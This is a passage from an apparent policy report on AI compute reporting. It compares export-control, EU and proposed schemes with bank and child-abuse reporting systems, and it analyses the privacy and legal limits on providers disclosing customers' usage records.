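Foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. WilmerHale points out that the licence requirement applies to whoever possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it.

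Shipments already on their way on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Data centres already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the rule for not defining "significant volume" in this provision and for leaving unclear whether operators must add together the compute that separate restricted customers use. An operator could therefore have perfect measurements of its chips and still not know whether it was above the threshold.

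#### Doubts about the legal basis

The bureau may not have the power to enforce every part of the rule. It used to advise that export law covered goods, software and technology but not the service of computing, a position it took in 2009 and confirmed in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. That support suggests that the bureau once thought it needed this authority, but Congress has not passed the bill.

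The bureau now argues that an export rule from 2023 already applied to some remote customers. It says the supplier needed a licence if a restricted company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's compute. The bureau invites companies that broke this requirement to disclose it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". Companies that relied on the older advice have good reason to contest them, though some may disclose past arrangements rather than risk a penalty. Those disclosures would tell the government about existing compute use that no regular report covers.

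### Reports on data centres

Some governments require reporting about data centres rather than their customers. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database every year. The reports include energy and water use, floor area, reuse of waste heat, and server and storage capacity. The EU collects this information to improve energy efficiency and publishes only national and EU-wide totals.

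The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to cover many AI clusters. Based on the earlier figure of more than 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, 500 kilowatts would power about 400 H100s, roughly half the number in the US remote-access rule. But a site of that size might contain no AI chips. Because the operator reports only once a year, the figures can't show whether a cluster was unusually busy on a particular weekend or who was using it.

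Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of graphics chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The brief article gives no threshold, timetable or penalty. If Malaysia collects both figures for each site, officials could compare them. For example, a data centre that declares 400 chips but draws 20 megawatts probably has many more machines, although the others might be ordinary servers.

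Malaysia could then also compare the declared imports with American records, since US suppliers must now report monthly on some deliveries to the country. The two governments would have to share the data, and neither country's records would identify who rents the chips.

In the United States, a House bill, H.R. 9183, also concerns reporting at the data-centre level. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

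### The schemes compared

| Scheme and status | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | What they report | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110: rescinded in January 2025 | Developers and cluster owners, to the US Department of Commerce | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or a cluster of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Training, security and test results, or a cluster's location and capacity | Continuing, without fixed dates | National defence and AI safety |
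| January 2024 proposal: unfinished when the order ended | US cloud firms and their foreign resellers, to Commerce | A foreign customer's large training run (identity checks cover all foreign customers) | Customer, expected operations, dates and chips | Within 15 days, with a yearly certificate on identity checks | Tracing foreign hackers, and learning of foreign training |
| September 2024 proposal: unfinished when the order ended | Developers and cluster owners, to Commerce | The order's thresholds, including plans for the next six months | A notice, then answers about security and tests | Every quarter | National defence and early warning |
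| Egan and Heim's scheme: proposal from 2023 | Compute providers, to the US government | Enough compute for frontier training, revised over time | Customers that match a high-risk profile | When the provider finds a match | Oversight of frontier training, and closing a gap in export controls |
| EU AI Act: in force | Developers, to the European Commission | Training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | That the model has reached or will reach the threshold | Within two weeks | Deciding which models need stricter duties |
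| State laws: in force in California, from January 2027 in New York and Illinois | Developers, to state authorities | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations brings a developer under the law | Certain incidents, but no regular compute figure | After an incident | Preventing catastrophic harm |
| November 2026 rule, monthly reports: in force | Chip suppliers, to the Bureau of Industry and Security | Licence-free deliveries to US-owned recipients in five countries | Parties, destination, chips, TPP and dates | Every month | Keeping chips from restricted countries |
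| EU energy rules: in force | Data-centre operators, to a European database | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Energy, water and equipment capacity | Every year | Energy efficiency |
| Malaysia's plan: announced in November 2026 | Data centres, presumably to the government | Not specified | Imports of graphics chips, and power use | Not specified | Not specified |

The laws in force cover mostly separate parts of the supply chain. In Europe, developers report large training runs and data centres report electricity use. In the United States, suppliers report some chip deliveries. None of these reports includes how many chip-hours each customer used on a given day, which the agency in the hospital case would want from the provider.

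### Who is outside the rules

An organisation that owns its chips has no outside provider to check on it or report it. Biden's order would have covered it if the cluster was very large, and the EU AI Act covers it if it develops a large enough model for the European market. A company with a few hundred chips that only runs open-weight models would have been covered by neither. In Europe its data centre might have to report electricity use, but the company wouldn't have to explain what it used the chips for.

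National rules are also hard to apply to foreign providers. The January 2024 proposal would have covered American cloud firms and their resellers, but not independent providers abroad. The November 2026 rule goes further because it applies to chips anywhere in the world, though only to chips under US export control. Even so, a foreign provider with no restricted customers can rent out any number of those chips without reporting who uses them.

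If a customer divides its work among several providers, each provider knows only its own part. The November rule adds up compute across linked data centres, but unrelated companies don't combine their customer records. The EU avoids this problem for training by asking the developer for the total. For inference, an authority would need reports from all the providers and a reliable way to recognise the same customer in each, but no scheme in the table provides for that.

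No scheme in the table covers consumer hardware. The thresholds apply to large clusters, powerful data-centre chips or whole buildings, and lawmakers chose them partly to leave ordinary users alone. A threshold low enough to cover a good home computer would also cover gamers, film editors and students. Authorities would receive an enormous number of reports without evidence of what most of those people were doing.

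## Could authorities act on the reports they receive?

Suppose a law required compute providers to report large-scale inference. A provider reports that a company registered in the spring has started running a model on 600 H100s day and night, enough for about 1,000 agents. The report gives the company's name, the type and number of chips, and the dates, and describes the work only as "inference". An official then has to find out whether the company is a start-up with a popular new product or a front for a criminal group.

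### From receipt to feedback

The authority first checks that the report is complete. Software can do most of this if every provider fills in the same form. If providers choose their own formats, engineers have to convert the figures before anyone can compare customers.

Analysts then search other records for the company's owners, earlier reports about it, and chips it rents elsewhere. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports from banks, has some of this information. In early 2024, FinCEN also began collecting information on who owns or controls companies, and GAO describes a five-phase programme for giving other agencies access to it.

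The official must then triage the reports, deciding which are worth a person's time. To do this, the official needs to know how ordinary AI companies behave, since a jump to 600 chips may be normal in the week a product launches. If harmful users are as rare as in the earlier example, the official will have to discard nearly every report.

If the company still looks odd, the authority questions it. One phone call might be enough to explain innocent activity, but a guilty company could delete its logs once contacted, so it makes sense to ask the provider to preserve its own records first. The authority can then refer the case to the police, a cybersecurity agency or a foreign government. Afterwards, somebody should tell the provider whether its report was useful.

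| Step | People needed | Legal power needed | Who comes closest today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Data engineers | A duty on providers to file | The Bureau of Industry and Security for some chip deliveries, and the EU's AI Office for large training runs |
| Matching | Analysts with access to several databases | Permission to combine records | The bureau for export records, and FinCEN for bank and ownership records |
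| Triage | People who know how AI companies use chips | Access to the reports | Britain's AISI and the US standards institute have technical staff, but no such reports |
| Questions | Investigators and lawyers | Power to demand answers and preserve records | The AI Office for model developers, the bureau for chip suppliers, and police in a criminal case |
| Referral | Police and cybersecurity specialists | Permission to share the file, and power to search or arrest | The FBI and other police forces |
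| Feedback | Staff who follow cases to the end | Permission to disclose results | Nobody, for customers' compute use |

No agency in the table could handle the Friday report from beginning to end. Egan and Heim recommend building the capacity to run and enforce their scheme inside the Department of Commerce, using expertise from elsewhere in the government. That suits a scheme about export controls, which the department already enforces. For an attack on hospitals, the department would have to pass the file to the FBI, which would also need people who can interpret chip-hours.

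### Millions of bank reports

American banks file two main kinds of report. They must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. They file a suspicious activity report when they judge that a transaction may involve money laundering, tax evasion or another crime.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. About 335,000 banks and other businesses file reports with FinCEN. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the system, calculates that FinCEN receives roughly 78,000 reports of all kinds a day.

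Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4 per cent of the roughly 167 million cash reports that banks and other businesses filed from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). GAO did not study use by intelligence agencies, and an unopened report may still turn up in a search years later. Even so, GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed.

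Reports based on suspicion are much more likely than cash reports to start an investigation. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, opened 11.7 per cent of their 2025 cases because of a report to FinCEN. Of those cases, 89.3 per cent began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2 per cent with a cash report. Since banks filed more than four times as many cash reports, a suspicious activity report was roughly 40 times as likely to start a case. The comparison is rough because some cases will have come from earlier years' reports and the figures cover only one agency.

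Both kinds of report are more useful once investigators have a suspect. In 88.6 per cent of the cases the IRS investigators opened, at least one report was linked to the main suspect, and 66.8 per cent of the main suspects had a cash report. The IRS defends the fixed cash threshold because it produces standardised data that can reveal patterns and criminal networks. The case figures don't prove that the reports helped, since many honest business owners have cash reports too. But they suggest that an authority should judge compute records by how well they help investigators answer later questions, as well as by how many cases they start.

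### Why banks file too much

A bank can face a large fine for missing a criminal, while an unnecessary report takes only staff time. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, including one on TD Bank. A cautious compliance officer will therefore report doubtful cases.

If each suspicious activity report took an employee two hours (an illustrative figure), 4.8 million reports would take about 4,800 full-time employees. Banks must also spend staff time examining transactions that they decide not to report.

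A former IRS investigator writes in Mondaq that banks often spent significant time and resources on suspicious activity reports, but based many of them largely on cash activity. The law firm Davis Polk quotes John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, criticising banks for "flooding the system with structuring data on businesses they know are legitimate". ("Structuring" means splitting up cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 threshold.)

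The government has started to relax its demands. In guidance from October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to discourage work that doesn't produce critical information for investigators. For instance, a bank doesn't have to separately review a customer after each report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued.

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, FinCEN acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. Regulators would generally take significant action against a bank that had set up a proper programme only over "significant or systemic failures". This should weaken the incentive to report everything. But according to the consultancy K2 Integrity, the proposal doesn't change the report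 forms or make agencies more open about how they use the reports.

Banks also get little help in learning which reports are worth filing. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that FinCEN can't tell them which reports were useful because police forces usually don't record this.

### Child-abuse reports and AI

US law requires technology companies to report child sexual abuse material on their services once they know about it. They send these reports to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that sorts them and makes them available to police. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 of them, or about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

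NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough for police to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. It classed 18.8 million reports as referrals and 4.5 million as "informational", because they had too little information or contained widely shared material that companies had already reported many times. These figures add up to 23.3 million, more than the total of 21.3 million, and NCMEC doesn't explain the difference. Depending on which total is right, 81 to 88 per cent of reports contained enough for police to act on, though this doesn't measure how many they investigated.

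AI has made the totals harder to interpret. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC. Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of these after detecting possible abuse material in AI training data, and those reports contained nothing that police could use to find an offender or a victim. Without them, the total rose five- or sixfold instead of 22-fold. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) adds that another 133,000 reports didn't contain enough information to show how anyone had used AI.

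Companies often leave out useful information even when NCMEC's reporting form asks for it. Since October 2023, they have been able to mark a file as AI-generated. From January 2023 to December 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 files, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

Feedback seems to improve companies' reports. NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance. Its annual report also names 12 companies that, in more than half of their reports, left out the information needed to identify the right police force. Three of them, including Amazon's AI division and X.AI, had improved significantly by early 2026. NCMEC doesn't show that its criticism led to these improvements, but it was at least able to tell each company what was missing.

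A change in the law can also increase the number of reports when the amount of crime stays the same. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after Congress made such reports compulsory. NCMEC thinks the new figure is closer to the real scale of the problem. A new duty to report compute would probably cause a similar jump, so an authority shouldn't treat the first year's figures as a trend.

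### Lessons from aviation and medicine

Like AI developers, compute providers may keep quiet about mistakes if a report could lead to a fine. Ansari recommends borrowing two principles from aviation, where reporting is separate from legal liability and the bodies that investigate accidents are independent of both airlines and regulators. Otherwise companies may suppress reports, or regulators may politicise them.

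For compute, such protection could cover a provider that promptly reports its own mistake, such as accepting a false identity, but not one that ignored repeated warnings. The government would be unable to punish some careless companies, but it would learn of mistakes it might never have discovered.

Drug regulators collect reports of side effects from medicines already in use. Ansari considers this a good model for monitoring AI systems after release, partly because the regulator rather than the manufacturer runs the reporting system. Most side effects are minor, so the regulator has to find the few serious ones.

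Figures on total use help authorities decide which reports to investigate first. Suppose doctors report 200 heart problems among patients taking one drug and 50 among patients taking another. If 10 million people take the first and 500,000 take the second, the reported rates are 2 and 10 per 100,000. The second drug looks five times as risky despite having fewer reports, so the regulator would start there. It would still have to rule out the possibility that doctors are more likely to report problems with that drug.

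Aviation authorities can compare the number of reported aircraft faults with the total number of flights. For AI, an authority could roughly compare compute providers by dividing the number of confirmed attacks from each by the chip-hours its customers used for inference. Providers could report these chip-hour totals every quarter without naming any customers.

### What a bank sees and a compute provider doesn't

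A bank can reasonably suspect a crime because it sees money move from one account to another. If the recipient is a known fraudster, the payment may itself be part of the crime. An image sent to the CyberTipline can also be evidence. A compute record, by contrast, shows only that chips were in use. The damage happens elsewhere, perhaps on a hospital's network, and the compute provider may never hear about it.

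Early action is also easier against stolen money than against harmful uses of AI, because authorities can sometimes freeze money after it has been taken. In fiscal 2025, victims reported more than $362.6 million in stolen funds to a FinCEN programme that works with foreign authorities, and those authorities froze $182.2 million of it, about half. A provider can stop an attacker's next computation, but it can't recover data the attacker has already copied.

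A general duty to report suspicious compute use would therefore force a chip-rental company to guess which customers to report. If it faced a fine for guessing wrong, it would probably report every start-up that grew quickly. A duty to report customers whose compute use exceeds a fixed threshold suits these companies better, because they can measure use without judging anyone's motives, and an auditor can check whether they filed. The bank figures suggest that such reports will start few investigations, so the threshold should be high enough to produce a short list of the largest users.

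Reports based on suspicion make sense where a company can see something specific. Providers could report a large customer that refuses to identify its owners, or one that says it is running inference while its chips show signs of training. A model host can read requests, so it can recognise some attacks, much as a platform recognises an illegal image.

Customers could evade a fixed reporting threshold by dividing their work, as people do with cash transactions. Treasury has required banks to add together related cash transactions since 1987, but GAO found that some filers were still unsure how to do it. Adding up compute across providers would be even harder. US law allows banks to share information about suspected money laundering, and more than 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned such exchanges in fiscal 2025. Egan and Heim want the government to explain what information competition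 law would let cloud companies share.

### Designing a workable scheme

A compute scheme would have one advantage over banking, because a few cloud companies own most of the large clusters outside China. An authority could know every major filer and telephone the person responsible for a poor report. But the CyberTipline shows that having a few dominant filers doesn't guarantee usable reports. Just over 300 companies submitted reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters, yet over 10 per cent of the industry's reports didn't contain enough information to show where the offence had occurred.

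A standard form would help if it were short and collected only information that somebody uses. GAO recommended removing rarely used fields from the cash report. A compute form could probably be limited to the customer's verified identity, the contract or machines, the chip model, chip-hours, dates, location and broad kind of work.

Most records could stay with the provider until an investigator needs them. In banking, for example, police with credible evidence against somebody can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they have accounts or transactions in that person's name. In fiscal 2025, police made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations, and banks reported 64,259 matches. This gives the government much less information than 21.5 million cash reports do.

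The authority should also record what happened to each report and tell the provider. Otherwise, neither will learn which reports are useful. Investigators may have to keep some details secret, but they can usually say that a report lacked a date or came too late.

The law should set a date for reviewing the compute threshold. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO found that this adjustment would have reduced the number of cash reports by at least 90 per cent every year since 2014. A compute threshold can become outdated much faster. If customers' use of compute quadrupled every year, a fixed threshold would fall just as far behind in about 17 months. But a review date may not be enough. Congress ordered a review of the cash threshold by January 2022, and it was still $10,000 when GAO reported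 in December 2024. Officials would find it harder to neglect a compute threshold that expired unless they renewed it.

Foreign providers would also have to cooperate. FinCEN belongs to a network of 182 national offices that exchange financial information, and in fiscal 2025 it answered 1,115 of their 1,131 requests. Ansari argues that financial monitoring has kept working despite cross-border evasion only because of such arrangements, and that a scheme for inference would need similar ones.

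In the hospital case, a request for records would be more useful than routine reports, because eight rented H100s would be far below any sensible reporting threshold. Police who ask banks about a suspect can send a name, but the agency has only a few hours on Saturday night and some network addresses from the hospitals' logs. A provider that had kept its records in a standard form could search for customers who were running chips at that time and connected to those addresses. The result might include innocent customers, so the agency would need legal authority to ask for it.

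## How far would reporting intrude on customers' privacy, and what does the law allow?

An investigative journalist could easily be one of those innocent customers. Suppose a source in a government ministry gives her two million internal files. She doesn't want an AI company to see them, so she rents eight H100s for the weekend and runs an open-weight model over the files herself. Her bill looks the same as the hospital attackers'. How much the authorities learn about her depends on what the provider has to hand over.

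### What each kind of report reveals

The table lists the reports from least to most intrusive. It also includes a hypothetical fertility clinic that rents chips to run a chatbot for its patients.

| What the report contains | What it reveals about the journalist | What it reveals about the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| National totals | Nothing, unless a category has very few customers | Nothing, with the same exception |
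| Customer's identity | She or her newspaper rents AI chips | The clinic uses AI for something |
| Amounts and dates | Her heavy use began the day after the leak | How busy the chatbot is, and whether it is growing |
| Technical signals | She is probably running a model, not training one | The model answers requests day and night |
| Prompts, outputs or code | The files, and perhaps the source's name | Patients' names, test results and worries |

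Reading customers' content is by far the most intrusive, but dates can be damaging too. If a ministry knows when files were leaked, a list of reporters who rented chips that weekend could lead it to the reporter who received them, and then to her source. The ministry would need both the names and the rental dates to do this.

Records of network connections are more sensitive than records of chip-hours. The journalist's might show where she was working or who sent her files, and the clinic's might include patients' home network addresses. The search that would help most in the hospital case depends on these records, because it would look for customers who connected to particular addresses on Saturday night.

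A model host's records for each account can also reveal a lot about a person, such as when they are awake. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology.

A high reporting threshold would keep both the journalist and the clinic out of routine reports, which would mostly name large companies. Officials would be more likely to notice the journalist or the clinic when an agency searches providers' records after an attack.

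### The Fourth Amendment and records held by companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Officials carry out a search when they intrude on something a person reasonably expects to keep private. Police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Before issuing one, a judge must find probable cause and specify what the police may search.

Under the "third-party doctrine", people lose much of this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by a bank. Three years later it reached the same conclusion about the telephone numbers a person dials. In *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs similarly,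 because providers use these records for ordinary business.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to seven days of phone-location records. It reasoned that the records revealed far more about a person than a bank slip does, and that people hardly choose to share them, since carrying a phone is part of modern life.

The US Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for Google's location records. Google first gave them anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. The police then chose some of those phones, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, still without names. Finally, the police asked for the identities of three users. One of them was Okello Chatrie,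 whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

The justices decided by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search, even though the records covered only two hours and Chatrie had switched on the location service himself. The majority compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which people store on Google's servers but reasonably regard as their own.

The decision left the older rulings on bank and telephone records in place. Records of a company's chip-hours reveal much less than a map of someone's movements, and few people need to rent a cluster to take part in daily life. Lu's conclusion about usage records therefore probably still holds, although she wrote before the ruling. Prompts are more like the emails and documents that the Court used as a comparison, especially when someone types them into a phone.

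Courts may still disagree about prompts, because *Chatrie* concerned only location records. Search queries can be as personal as chatbot prompts, but Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, contrasts that ruling with *Chatrie*.

Like the Virginia police, the agency in the hospital case has no suspect, so it has to search the records of many innocent customers. If it asks for connection records, a court might well consider them similar to location data. A warrant would be the safer choice, though the Supreme Court noted that police can sometimes search without one in an emergency.

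Even with a warrant, a search might be unlawful. The justices sent the case back to an appeals court to decide whether the Google warrant was valid. Chatrie argues that the warrant left the police too free to choose whose movements to examine more closely.

### When a provider becomes a government agent

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If a provider looks through a customer's files for its own reasons and finds evidence of a crime, the police can generally use what it found. But if the provider searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as a government agent, and the search must then satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

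Lu explains that the Supreme Court has never set a clear test for when a company's search counts as a government search, so appeals courts use several. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government. Others ask whether the government compelled the search.

Most of the cases concern images of child abuse. The law that makes companies report these images does not make companies scan for them. Several appeals courts have therefore decided that companies that scan voluntarily are not government agents. In one case, a bare statement that Facebook had an independent business reason for scanning was enough to support that conclusion.

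A compute provider that reports figures from its bills has not searched anything, so it faces little risk under these tests. Lu thinks the same is true of the US proposal of January 2024, which asked cloud firms to report foreign training runs they knew about but did not ask them to look for any.

A duty to run a workload classifier would be legally more doubtful. Providers already collect chip readings to keep their machines working, but they might have no business reason to look for undeclared training. A court would also have to decide whether analysing the readings is a search. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house by measuring the heat coming from it. A chip's power use similarly reveals something about the work it is doing, but that ruling depended largely on the law's special protection of the home.

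If software flags an account and no employee looks at it, police who open the files may see more than the company did. Lu reports that two appeals courts have held that the government went beyond the company's own search in such cases, while two others have held that it did not. The company could reduce this risk by having an employee check each alert first, but it would need its own reasons for the check.

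### The Stored Communications Act

A statute may protect a record even where the Constitution doesn't. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies can give the government if they store or process data for the public. A firm that rents out chips probably falls under it as a "remote computing service".

| Record | Example | What investigators usually need |
|---|---|---|
| Basic customer details | Name, address, payment method, session times and network addresses | A subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval |
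| Other records about a customer | Detailed usage logs | A court order based on specific facts that show the records matter to a criminal investigation |
| Content | The journalist's files or a patient's questions | A warrant, in practice |

The Act protects session times no more than it protects a customer's name, although the two together could expose the journalist. While investigators apply for permission to see existing records, they can also require a provider to preserve them for 90 days, and can renew the demand once. The agency in the hospital case could make this demand on Saturday night.

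The provider might be able to volunteer records that night. The Act allows this if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. Break-ins at nine hospitals could qualify.

Routine reports are harder to justify under the Act. It forbids these companies from giving the government records about a customer unless an exception applies. Congress wrote an exception for reports of child-abuse images, but not for compute reports. It would probably have to add one before providers could regularly name their customers to a federal agency. National totals would not need an exception, since they don't concern any particular customer.

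The January 2024 proposal relied on a law from the 1970s that gives the president emergency economic powers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, point out that legal scholars had criticised earlier expansive uses of that law. If the proposal had taken effect, a court might have had to decide whether those powers overrode the Stored Communications Act.

### Encryption and the First Amendment

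Amazon, Microsoft and Google let cloud customers keep their own encryption keys, and offer confidential computing, which hides data from the provider even while the chips process it. If a law required these companies to find out what a customer's model was for, they might have to build a backdoor around their own protections. Lu warns that this would revive an old dispute. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass the security of a shooter's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never fully resolved whether it could force Apple to help.

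Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data have a reasonable expectation of privacy in it, much as people do in the contents of a locked box. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued the opposite in 2001, comparing encrypted text to a foreign language, which the police are free to translate. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since become more willing to treat digital data differently from physical objects. *Chatrie* strengthens that reply, though it didn't involve encryption.

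Lu's other objection rests on the First Amendment, which also protects companies' freedom not to speak. The government can still require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, if this is not too burdensome. Lu thinks a customer's name, or the date and size of a training run, would pass this test. A provider's opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not, because the provider would be guessing.

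Lu also thinks an order to write a backdoor would be compelled speech. She argues that encryption software expresses a company's promises about privacy, so the order would force the company to contradict itself. A court would allow the order only if it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An order for a backdoor into every customer's data would probably fail that test, because few customers are doing anything dangerous and those who are could add their own encryption.

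The argument about backdoors is less certain than the one about opinions. US courts have protected some computer code as speech, but many distinguish it from code that merely performs a function. A judge could decide that a decryption tool is merely functional.

Supporters of compute reporting can reply that providers already have usage records, so they would not need to decrypt anything to report them. Lu agrees that reports limited to these records would probably be lawful.

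The argument that reporting need not intrude on customers' privacy is weaker when a form asks what a model is for or what it can do. The January 2024 proposal covered models that could help with cyberattacks, but Lu notes that it didn't say how anyone should determine this. The exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 export rule raises the same problem. A provider can pass on the customer's own description without decrypting anything, but it may be unable to check that the description is true.

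Officials may also ask for more information over time. Usage records rarely show whether a customer is an attacker or a programmer, so officials who learn little from them have a reason to request content. Lu acknowledges that a reporting scheme becomes less useful as regulators receive less information.

Encryption also offers little protection from a model host, because the host has to read a request to answer it. The host could report the clinic's patients without any backdoor, and only the law and its own policies would stop it.

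### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. This includes the name of the employee who ordered a company's chips, and the journalist's records if she rents in her own name, but not the company's chip-hours by themselves. The patients' questions are health data, which the regulation protects more strictly.

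A European country could still require compute reports if its law served a public interest and was proportionate, meaning that it collected no more personal data than that interest justified. Quarterly totals from providers would easily meet this standard, but a record of every citizen's chatbot use probably would not, since a government could pursue most of the same aims with much less data.

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled repeatedly on a similar question, whether governments can make phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. These records show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In 2014 the court struck down an EU law that required companies to keep them for between six months and two years. In 2016 it ruled that countries could not make companies keep everyone's records to fight crime, even serious crime. In 2022 it rejected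 a German law even though it required only ten weeks' retention for most of these records and four weeks for location data.

The court has allowed exceptions. A government facing a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security can order general retention for a limited time, subject to independent review. For serious crime, it can order companies to keep records on particular groups or places, or to preserve records they already hold. The court is more permissive about records that only identify customers. In 2024 it accepted general retention of internet addresses to investigate even ordinary offences, if companies store them separately enough from other data that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life.

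These rulings don't apply directly to firms that rent out chips, but the court would probably reason similarly about them. A list of companies that rent very large clusters resembles the identity records the court has allowed, while a duty to keep connection times for every user of every model looks more like the laws it rejected. In the hospital case, European authorities could more easily justify an order to preserve records from one weekend.

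### Reports about foreign customers to Washington

The January 2024 proposal was aimed at foreign customers, most of whom get little protection from the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners who are outside the United States and have no substantial connection with it. A French journalist who rents chips from an American cloud company might therefore have less protection from the US government than an American colleague.

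Allison and Triolo described unease in Europe and Asia about that proposal. The CLOUD Act, which the United States passed in 2018 to help its courts obtain data held on servers abroad, had caused a backlash in France. Europeans also remembered Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that US reporting plans raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets, and could "reinforce American dominance". Some of this concern was commercial, since France has its own AI company, Mistral.

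Under the GDPR, an American reporting duty is not by itself a valid reason to hand over a European's personal data. A US authority's demand is generally enforceable in the EU only under an international agreement. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. Allison and Triolo thought that customer checks could give European privacy campaigners a new reason to challenge such transfers.

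The proposal never took effect, but the customer checks in the November 2026 export rule raise some of the same concerns. For example, if a European company rents chips in Malaysia, details about its owners could reach an American supplier, which must be able to show them to US officials.

Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would then exchange selected information under agreed rules. American cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had notified its government. This seems workable for large training runs, because the developer knows the total compute used and few companies are involved. It would help less in the hospital case, because attackers abroad would not report themselves.

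### How long providers keep their logs

Model hosts already store much of this data temporarily. Ansari found that OpenAI normally keeps it for 30 days and Google for 90. OpenAI also offers approved customers a no-retention option, which suits a clinic or law firm but leaves no prompts for an investigator to read later.

Logs of suspected misuse can last much longer. Under its 2025 consumer policies, Anthropic could keep conversations flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, and the scores those systems assigned for up to seven years. If users agreed to let Anthropic train on their chats, it could keep those chats for up to five years.

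A court can override a company's normal schedule for deleting data. In May 2025 an American judge in a copyright lawsuit brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new conversations lasted until late September and did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements.

Companies usually keep bills longer than any of these logs, because tax and accounting rules require them to keep bills for years. If the journalist had used a commercial model, her prompts might have been deleted after a month while the record of her spending remained. She rented chips instead, so the provider never had her prompts unless it looked inside the rented machines.

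Companies may also respond to official demands by keeping less data. The Supreme Court reports that in 2018 Google received 982 warrants like the one in *Chatrie*, and in 2020 it received more than 11,000. In July 2025 Google moved users' location histories onto their own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. If customers came to see model hosts as an extension of the police, the hosts could similarly offer more services that keep no logs.

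### Legal safeguards

A compute-reporting law could list the permitted uses of the records, such as overseeing very large training runs and investigating serious attacks. It should forbid other uses, including searching for a journalist's source. Without such a limit, the ministry could ask for the customer list that the hospital investigators had collected.

Providers should have to keep usage records longer than content. News of OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal took 84 days to reach the agency concerned, so a provider that deleted usage records after 30 days could often have none left when a victim asked. Keeping large customers' chip-hours and dates for a year would cover many such delays. Requiring providers to keep every prompt that long is much harder to justify, because investigators can ask them to preserve content once they suspect a particular account. The authority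 should also delete its copies of records that turn out to be irrelevant.

The same restrictions should also apply when an agency passes records to another agency or a foreign government, and the agency should have to record who received them. Otherwise, records from a request about hospitals could be kept permanently and used in unrelated investigations.

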